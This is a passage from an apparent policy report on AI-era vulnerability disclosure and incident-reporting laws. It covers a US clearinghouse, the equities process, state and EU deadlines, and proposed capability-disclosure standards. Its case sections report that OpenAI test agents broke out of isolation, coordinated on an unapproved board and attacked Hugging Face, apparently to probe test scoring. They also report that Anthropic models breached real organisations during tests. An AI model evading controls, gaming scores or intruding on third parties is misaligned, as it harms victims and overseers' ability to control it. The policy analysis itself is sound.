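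Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts, and that without more money some reports could wait for weeks or months. A finder who uses Anthropic's or Project Zero's shorter deadlines might publish before a coordinator has opened the report. The executive order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

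A database of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target. Moussouris argues that an attacker doesn't need to break into a thousand organisations if one clearinghouse holds all their flaws. The government's security record gives this worry some support. She notes that access keys to CISA's cloud accounts had sat in a public code repository for six months. In November, hackers got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the CIA and FBI also suffered breaches, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. None of these incidents is known to have involved Gold Eagle. A well-protected central system could still be safer than many poorly protected ones, but a single break-in would expose far more flaws.

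Several experts also objected to the Treasury's role, although its leadership has some logic because large banks were among the first users of Mythos Preview. Moussouris said that coordination depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades, and that the Treasury has neither those relationships nor that mission. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor argued that Congress had already given the job to CISA, and that the administration should restore the staff and partnerships CISA had lost. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was also absent from President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators.

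Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins noted that the order does not address whether the public could obtain submissions under the Freedom of Information Act, or whether regulators could use them in enforcement. This matters especially to banks because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury. A national bank that reported a flaw in its own systems would be reporting to the department that contains its supervisor.

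A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection from lawsuits and regulatory action, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm suggested that participants also use contracts to protect themselves. Shane Barney of Keeper Security told GovCIO Media & Research that without clearer protection, companies might hesitate to disclose flaws, especially flaws that have no fix yet.

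The government's main reply is that Gold Eagle adds a channel without replacing any. CISA says it supplements the work of private companies and the security community, and still directs traditional reports to VINCE. This addresses the fear that the government will take over disclosure. It does less to answer Stamos, who thinks private efforts already work, or Moussouris, who counted three new ones in the month before the launch: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Each additional channel that doesn't share its records with the others is another source of duplicate reports.

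Published results would settle much of this, but there was no sign of any by early December. The White House claimed in July that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports, but in late October Gazlay was still talking mostly about preparation. He didn't say how many flaws had been confirmed, duplicates removed or patches released. Moussouris had recommended measuring, before the programme started, how quickly and how often organisations fixed flaws, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped. If officials have not recorded that baseline, they will have trouble reconstructing it, because the number of reports and the speed of patching both changed during the year.

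### Would the government use a flaw it receives?

A government that learns of an unfixed flaw in Heron can warn Heron's maker, or keep quiet and use the flaw to read a foreign official's messages. It cannot do both for long, because a patch would protect the official as well as the government's own citizens.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell vendors about software flaws its agencies know of. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies then consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and what intelligence or police work the government would lose by revealing it. They can tell the vendor, withhold the flaw, or choose a middle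 course, such as issuing protective advice without describing the flaw in detail. They review withheld flaws each year. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA, have seats, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

Executive Order 14409 does not mention this process. The charter exempts flaws found by security researchers or during incident response if they are meant to be disclosed quickly. Under the charter, agreements with private companies may also limit what the government can disclose. The answers below follow from that wording and are not official rulings.

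| How the government learns of the flaw | Does the process apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer or bank reports it to CISA for coordinated disclosure | Probably not, because of the exemption |
| Government engineers find it while scanning software for Gold Eagle | Probably, unless officials treat the scan as research meant for quick disclosure |
| NSA staff find it while testing an unreleased model | Probably |
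| A developer shows it to the NSA to demonstrate what a model can do | Unclear, and the developer's agreement with the NSA may matter |

The exemption is mostly good for reports sent to CISA, because no committee can vote to withhold the flaw. But it doesn't settle what other agencies may do with the flaw while the vendor works on a patch. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is one of the three departments behind Gold Eagle. An intelligence officer who could read a pending report could use the flaw for a few weeks, even though no one had decided to withhold it. A public rule on which staff can open pending cases would address this risk better than the equities process does.

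Developers can protect themselves by telling the vendor first. The government then cannot keep the flaw secret from the vendor, and any deadline limits how long the flaw stays useful. Under its new policy, Anthropic tells the vendor first and reports to an external coordinator only if the vendor has not answered after 15 days. However, the coordinator then receives many flaws whose vendors are unresponsive. Those flaws are likely to stay unfixed longest, which makes them the most attractive to an intelligence agency.

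The flaws that government staff find themselves are harder to safeguard. An agency with early access to a model such as Astra could search widely used software for a month before any vendor had the model. Under the charter, the agency should submit the flaws it finds, but the process relies on representatives discussing each one. The US intelligence agencies reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023. Even a small team with a strong model could find more than that in a month, and the order does not increase the board's capacity.

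If AI makes other people more likely to find a flaw that an agency has withheld, the flaw loses its value to the agency sooner and exposes the public to more attackers, which favours disclosure. An agency that can easily find replacements with AI also gives up less when it discloses a flaw. But it could instead build up a large stock of flaws and disclose only those it needs least. Outsiders could tell which was happening only if the government published how many flaws it found with developers' models and how many it withheld.

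### Who heard about Mythos, and who did not

The British government had its own evidence about Mythos Preview from the start, because AISI tested the model. Most other governments had no such access in April. Anthropic extended access to other countries in June, about two months after the American members had begun, but most of the world was still left out. Thailand was outside these arrangements, so ThaiCERT's September warning about Astra could only pass on what OpenAI had said publicly.

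Executive Order 14409 could make the choice of foreign recipients more political, because participating developers may select trusted partners together with the US government. The stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, with no mention of allies. Officials might favour American utilities over a foreign software maker whose products those utilities use.

The banks that used Mythos Preview were financial regulators' most direct source of information, but Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms restricted what members could share until mid-May. A regulator can normally demand information from a bank it oversees, but it has to know what to ask for, and it has no similar power over AI developers.

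At his confirmation hearing to lead the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh told senators that the central bank needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI. On 1 December the heads of three other federal regulators and the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, answered similar questions in the House of Representatives, as FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports. Bowman said that the Fed worked "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how firms used AI to find and patch flaws. The OCC had published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI in November. The officials' answers concern their agencies' own defences and banks' use of AI models, not what AI developers had told the regulators.

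Small institutions depended on others to pass information to them. The executive order tells CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". New York's financial regulator advised the firms it supervises to review whether they needed to find and repair flaws faster. That advice suits a large bank better than a credit union that buys its software from an outside supplier, because the credit union can't write the patch itself. It has to rely on the supplier to do so, and on someone else to warn the supplier in time.

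## What must be reported by law, and how the 2026 incidents were reported

Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to show the US government a model before release, but five state and European laws set deadlines for telling a government that something has gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier models, and the European Union has one law for AI developers and another for software makers. Hardly any of the deadlines start when a developer discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, and the laws would have done little to speed up notice of three 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

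### The deadlines side by side

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and time limit | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
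| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | National response team and ENISA; 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | The national team can delay passing the report on | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
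| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | The same | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General, 72 hours | The same | The same as New York |

The state entries follow the wording of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is an unofficial copy of the Californian law; the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and *Section 1427 Violations* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states also require notice to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

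Only California's law was in force during 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the law's section on incident reports has no such delay.

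The EU's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

### When the clock starts

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". That phrase is vague, but the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.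 It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code in 2025.

The code also requires much more information than the state laws do. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, lists the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective measures and the root cause. The developer must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, a developer has 15 days to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It may file an amended report later but does not have to, so state officials may never learn how a model carried out an attack.

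A small difference in how the laws define the start of the reporting period could matter more than whether the period is 15 days or 72 hours. In California the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, while in Illinois it starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company that spends three weeks establishing whether its own model was behind a break-in could argue in California that it didn't discover the incident until the end of those weeks. In Illinois that argument would fail if the evidence had pointed to the model from the start. New York uses the Illinois wording "or" the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred as the start of the 72 hours, so a developer there might claim the later date.

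Software makers face different deadlines. If the maker of Heron, the hypothetical browser, learns at nine in the morning on 1 March 2027 that attackers are using the use-after-free, it must send an early warning by nine the next morning and a fuller notification by nine on 4 March. The final report is due 14 days after the fix, so if the maker ships a patch on 15 March, it has until 29 March. If nobody fixes the flaw, there is no deadline for the final report. The maker also has to tell affected users. These duties don't apply to volunteers who give software away outside any business.

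These reports will give governments another collection of unfixed flaws, one as attractive to thieves and spies as the American clearinghouse. The European collection should be far smaller, because it will include only the small share of flaws that attackers already use.

The fines also differ greatly. The state laws define a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of its revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine is at least 3% of revenue. The state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large ones, so a young company that trains a very large model but has little revenue faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't report.

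Fines aside, a company may avoid reporting a serious incident because it fears the report will be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has said that reporting is not such an admission. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use nearly identical definitions, and the definitions are narrow. An incident qualifies in any of these cases:

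- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

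A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Most computer break-ins cause far less harm. If a model shut down a clinic's records for a week, the developer would probably not have to report it unless patients were harmed because the developer had lost control of the model.

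The definition also treats hacking less strictly than weapons. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it's enough that a model gives a person expert-level help. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the espionage campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025, people still made a few of the decisions. If those attacks had caused $2 billion in damage, a developer could have argued that this human involvement was meaningful and that it didn't have to report the attacks to California under the cyberattack provision. Legislators may have wanted to keep ordinary crime out of a law about catastrophes. As a result, the law largely leaves out attacks in which people use AI as a tool, which is how the documented attackers have used it.

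It is stranger that none of the three states requires a report when a model is stolen until somebody is hurt, since software makers would urgently need to know if someone copied the weights of GPT-6 Astra. The EU's code requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt, because it counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Dangerous abilities without an incident

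The gap is widest before anything has gone wrong. Each row below covers an event in the development or use of a model that turns out to be very good at hacking.

| Event | EU AI Act and code | State laws | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer learns that training will pass the EU's threshold | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff discover that the model can break into browsers | Nothing until the pre-release report | A confidential summary within about three months, if the danger comes from internal use | Nothing |
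| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within five days | Nothing | Nothing |
| The developer releases the model | Report to the AI Office beforehand | Public report by the time of release | Nothing |
| Attackers exploit a flaw that the model found | Report, if the model was involved and the harm was serious | Report only in an extreme case | The software's maker sends a warning within 24 hours |

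The two-week notice comes closest to a duty to disclose an ability. Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes these in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer can send the notice before anybody has tested the model. The Commission learns that a powerful model is coming, but the notice need not mention browsers, and it could look much the same for a model that turned out to be poor at hacking.

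The EU's code also requires developers to submit a detailed report on a model's risks, including cyberattacks, and its safeguards before the model goes on the market. They can submit it as late as the day before, though an earlier report could be a useful warning. The report goes to the AI Office rather than to browser makers.

California and New York require a public transparency report before or at release. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. The duty begins when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving government testers access therefore does not count as deployment. Illinois also makes an exception for research.

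Early access for software makers is harder to classify. Many of Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. If they were mainly evaluating the model, Anthropic had not yet deployed it. But California's law arguably required a public report from the day they started if they were mainly searching their own products for flaws. Such a report would undermine the private head start that makes early access worthwhile. But the developer may redact details to protect public safety, so the report need not name a product or describe an exploit.

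One duty in the state laws does apply to models that are still inside the company. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule, while in New York the state must agree to it. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. On a three-month cycle, the summary could have reached California as late as 6 November, 64 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The duty also covers only what a model might do within the company, such as escaping its controls, and not what customers might do with it.

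Developers could close part of this gap themselves by promising in their published frameworks to warn software makers within a week of crossing a cyber threshold. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so such a promise would be enforceable. But none of the laws requires one, and the possibility of a fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to choose noncommittal wording, such as "aims to share" information, which a court could do little to enforce.

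Illinois's audits should show whether developers follow their own written policies. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, give it unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of its report. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. However, the audit covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor would examine the company's written procedure for handling incidents but would not necessarily check whether the company reported every incident to the state within 72 hours.

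Employees may report dangers that their company has no duty to report. A Californian developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for telling the authorities that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An engineer in such a role could therefore lawfully warn the Attorney General about a model's hacking ability when the company itself had nothing to report. This protection is valuable, but an early-warning system should not depend on employees' willingness to risk their careers.

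### Hugging Face, July

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that act on their own) were taking a cyber test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI therefore took seven to nine days to connect the attack with its own test, and Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public four days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, but it needed OpenAI to tell it who, because a company that suspects a criminal gang will search for different things from one that knows the intruder was a runaway test. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it had identified the agents.

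Whether California required a report depends on the clause about deception, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and no published estimate of the damage approaches $1 billion. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, found that they had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved. A prosecutor could call this a deceptive way around the developer's controls. OpenAI could answer that ignoring a barrier isn't deceiving the people who built it. The exception for tests that try to provoke deception would probably not help OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking. If the clause applied, the report was due by 4 August.

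The EU's code fits the case better, because a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. The five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, fell on 25 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began eight days later, so OpenAI would have faced no immediate penalty for missing it. Such reports are confidential in both Europe and California, and the public record does not show whether OpenAI filed one.

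The Cyber Resilience Act would not have helped even if its duties had begun by then, because they fall on the maker of the exploited software, not on the developer of the model that exploited it. The Act also defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without permission, and a vendor could reasonably question whether that term covers a program that exploits a flaw to do well in a test. The definition predates incidents like this one, so officials will probably have to settle the question in guidance.

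### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September

The incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

Judging by the months alone, roughly 32 to 91 days passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 before the government did, for a total of 72 to 101 days. The longer delay may have come before discovery. No reporting law could have shortened that delay, only better monitoring, because every reporting deadline starts from what the developer knows. A legal deadline could have reduced the later delay.

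The table shows when reports on this incident and the one at Hugging Face would have been due if each law had been in force and the incidents had met its definition.

| Incident and date of discovery | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| Medicare portal, if 1 August | 4 August | 6 August | 16 August |
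| Medicare portal, if 31 August | 3 September | 5 September | 15 September |

Notice on 10 September would have missed the New York, Illinois and EU deadlines no matter which day in August OpenAI found out. It would have met California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI had found out on 26 August or later.

However, none of these deadlines would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to officials in New York, Illinois, California or the EU. The state laws allow but do not require those officials to share reports with other parts of government, and California's and Illinois's lists of recipients include no foreign government. The AI Act mentions national authorities "as appropriate", meaning those of EU countries. Only the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life might extend to foreign authorities, because it requires notice to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident.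 But access to a health insurance portal does not obviously put anyone's life in danger.

The AI laws require the developer to report to a regulator but not to the victim, which is a more serious defect than long reporting deadlines. Someone who finds a software flaw ordinarily reports it first to whoever can repair the damage. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the developer may be the only party that knows about it.

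### Anthropic's tests, April to July

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests that it had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that malicious code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

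The earliest tests took place in April, 91 to 120 days before the disclosure on 30 July. Legally, the date on which Anthropic realised what had happened matters more. If 72-hour deadlines had applied, a report on 30 July would have been on time only if Anthropic had learned the relevant facts on or after 27 July. The corresponding dates are 25 July under the EU's code and 15 July in California. A public announcement also reaches more people than a report to a regulator, but the two are not the same.

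California's law probably did not apply. Code running on 15 systems is far from a billion dollars of damage, and a mistake in setting up a test does not suggest that the models deceived anybody. The EU's code could have applied, though the word "serious" leaves room for argument. A break-in at a real organisation is a cybersecurity breach even if the model was only following instructions for an exercise.

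Anthropic may therefore have disclosed more than the law required. The delay still put the three organisations at risk, because an intruder's access or code can remain on a system long after a test ends. Voluntary disclosure can work when a company wants to appear candid, but these organisations had no deadline to which they could hold Anthropic. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

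### The inquiries

The published findings on the Hugging Face incident come mainly from OpenAI and two outside groups that examined it, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. All three reported on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

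That finding helps to explain why existing categories fit badly. The agents broke into a real company without any of the motives that computer crime and incident reporting laws were written to address. The finding is also partly reassuring, because agents with a narrow aim may stop once they reach it, though Hugging Face still had to deal with the intrusion. METR called its investigation "brief", and it had to rely on access OpenAI gave it for evidence about what happened inside the company's systems.

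Public bodies can compel companies to hand over evidence they would rather withhold. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Neither Hawley's announcement nor the official's confirmation was a finding that a company had given notice too late.

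California may provide the next evidence on that question. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report each year, in anonymous and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. California's report will not name OpenAI or Anthropic. But if it includes no incidents for 2026, either the companies and their lawyers read the definition as narrowly as its wording allows, or they did not file reports they should have.

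## How a disclosure standard for dangerous capabilities could be written

None of the five state and European laws requires an AI developer to tell a browser maker that a new model can break into browsers. The Trump administration had talked of exploring a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, but Executive Order 14409 does not mention one, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out in June. Such a standard would have to specify what triggers a notice, who receives it, what it contains, when it is due, how the law protects it, and when the public is told.

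### The 2024 blueprint

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to warnings about a model's capabilities. The institute's researchers interviewed 66 people from government, industry and research, and revised the design as they went.

In the proposed design, a finder is anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, such as the developer's own testers, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The finder reports to a coordinator, an office in the US government that sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. CISA would lead a working group on hacking that also includes offices of the Energy and Treasury departments. Reports of a threat that could kill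 hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

The researchers expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, with most coming at first from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. They estimated that an office of 15 people could handle these for about $8 million a year. Even at 1,000 reports a year, each person would have three to four working days per report.

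In one of their scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws in several industries. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

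The scenario depends on defenders having a year before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so defenders might have only a third to a little over half of that year. A standard written now has to work faster than the 2024 design assumed.

### What should trigger a notice

A disclosure standard could describe something a model can do to real software, because the other options have clear drawbacks. Training compute is easy to count and gives the earliest warning, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can hack. Incidents provide clear evidence, but too late. Test scores are precise, though developers can train a model on similar exercises, and the best models soon get full marks.

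Many of the experts interviewed in 2024 complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything if they fear a penalty for silence, or nothing if they doubt that legal protection covers their reports.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends copying Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method that CISA uses for software flaws. An analyst records a few attributes of a flaw, such as its technical impact, whether attackers can automate its use, and its effect on public well-being. The combination leads to one of four decisions, from "Track" to "Act". The researchers preferred this to the better-known severity scores from 1 to 10, which they considered subjective and too narrowly technical.

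For a model, the attributes could be whether it needs human help, how many widely used products it can break into, and how many people can use it. A model that ten employees can use and that can break into one obsolete program would rate "Track", while one that can break into several current browsers and goes on sale next month would rate "Act". The standard would have to define its terms, since one official might take "high" harm to mean ten expected deaths and another might take it to mean a thousand.

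A workable standard for hacking would require a developer to report when its model has built a working exploit for a current, widely used product without human help, or when the developer cannot rule this out. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra on 6 August 2026 would probably have met the second condition. Some experts warned that reporting triggered by sudden jumps in capability would miss danger that builds up in small steps, so developers should also report at regular intervals.

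### Who should receive it

A single office gives finders an obvious place to report and spares companies from dealing with a dozen agencies. The 2024 proposal left open which office it should be. CISA knows infrastructure operators, while the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had expertise in AI. Companies would also have less to fear from reporting to the institute, because its parent agency does not regulate them.

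Executive Order 14409 gave the central role to the NSA instead. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

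These centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their government contracts restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, which limits the extra cost. But the Defense Department would choose them, and the NSA is part of that department. The plan therefore protects the centres from pressure by AI companies better than from pressure by the NSA, whose judgement they would check.

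Liu also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners". The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. At present, if the government and a developer pass over a software maker, it cannot tell whether it failed a requirement or was never considered.

OpenAI has published criteria for deciding which organisations to tell about critical flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the company considers an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it would need to prepare, and whether it can keep the information secret. The software's maintainers make the final choice. These criteria would also suit capability notices, but someone else would have to make the final choice because a capability has no maintainer.

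OpenAI's plan grew out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Under the plan, the maintainers and their technical partners first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it. They then give affected organisations, such as hosting companies, a head start before bringing in the government. The 2024 proposal involves the government much earlier. Both orders make sense, since only maintainers can repair a flaw, while a government can test a model and warn many industries. A developer whose model has just broken into a browser can send the flaws to the browser's maker and the capability notice to the government within days of each other.

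### What it should contain

The 2024 proposal lists what a report should include and leave out. The right-hand column below contains an assessment of each item for use in a notice about hacking.

| Item | 2024 proposal | Value in a notice about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the model and its developer or tester | Include | Lets recipients ask questions and recognise later notices about the same model |
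| All tests for dangerous capabilities, with results | Include | Essential, if the notice also gives the conditions and the computing budget |
| Current and planned safeguards | Include | Shows how long the ability is likely to stay contained |
| Amount, type and location of computing power | Include | The amount helps to predict when others will catch up; the location mostly helps a thief |
| Model design, training data and training methods | Leave out | Defenders don't need them, and rivals would want them |

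A browser maker would also need to know which products the developer tested, who can already use the model, and when the developer plans to release it. The release date is especially useful because the browser maker can work out how many weeks its engineers have to prepare.

Officials need evidence as well as a claim. Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that he needs "to see proof" before he tells anybody to act, MeriTalk reported. The notice doesn't have to include that proof if government testers can run the model and confirm the result themselves, which avoids putting a working exploit in a government database.

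Common forms would help, because the existing ones differ widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three systems accept anonymous reports. Most record a model's name but not its exact version, its settings or how the user reached it, all of which developers said they need to fix a problem.

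The work builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, which found that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. A researcher who finds a trick that works on five companies' models must fill in five different forms, and the companies rarely share the reports with one another. The researchers consulted 49 experts and built a form that starts with a few questions, then shows only the fields that apply. It has six required fields and can send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases.

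FLARE-AI covers systems that people already use and is designed mostly for flaws that a developer can correct. But it also accepts reports of "hazards", meaning conditions that may lead to an incident, and a model's ability to break into browsers is one. A standard for disclosing dangerous capabilities could therefore reuse FLARE-AI's form and routing, with extra fields for release dates and access.

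### How fast it should be due

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* calls for deadlines without choosing one. It cites a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. A capability is harder to confirm than a break-in, because a surprising result may come from a faulty test. To allow time for confirmation, a standard could require a short first notice followed by a full report, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does.

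If a comparable open-weight model appears four months after the discovery, a three-day delay in disclosure uses 2.5% of the time available to defenders, a 15-day delay uses 12.5%, and a three-month wait for the next quarterly summary uses 75%. State laws on incidents differ over whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days, but that difference matters much less than whether there is any deadline for disclosing capabilities.

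### How the law should protect it

Companies may fear that reporting will expose trade secrets, attract regulators' attention and damage their reputation. The 2024 proposal would exempt the reports from public records requests and have officials refuse any information about how a developer achieved a capability. If Congress passed no law, an agency could still make the same promises by contract. The Department of Homeland Security already signs agreements that limit what it may do with information it receives.

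The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives companies some of this protection and also shields them from antitrust claims, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But the law applies to threat information and defensive measures, and a statement that an unreleased model can escape a browser's sandbox is not obviously either. A new standard should therefore name capability notices.

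The 2015 law also needs renewing. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. Section 1706 of the defence bill that the House passed would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate failed in July to begin debate on its own defence bill, and in November 35 business associations asked Congress to keep Section 1706. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

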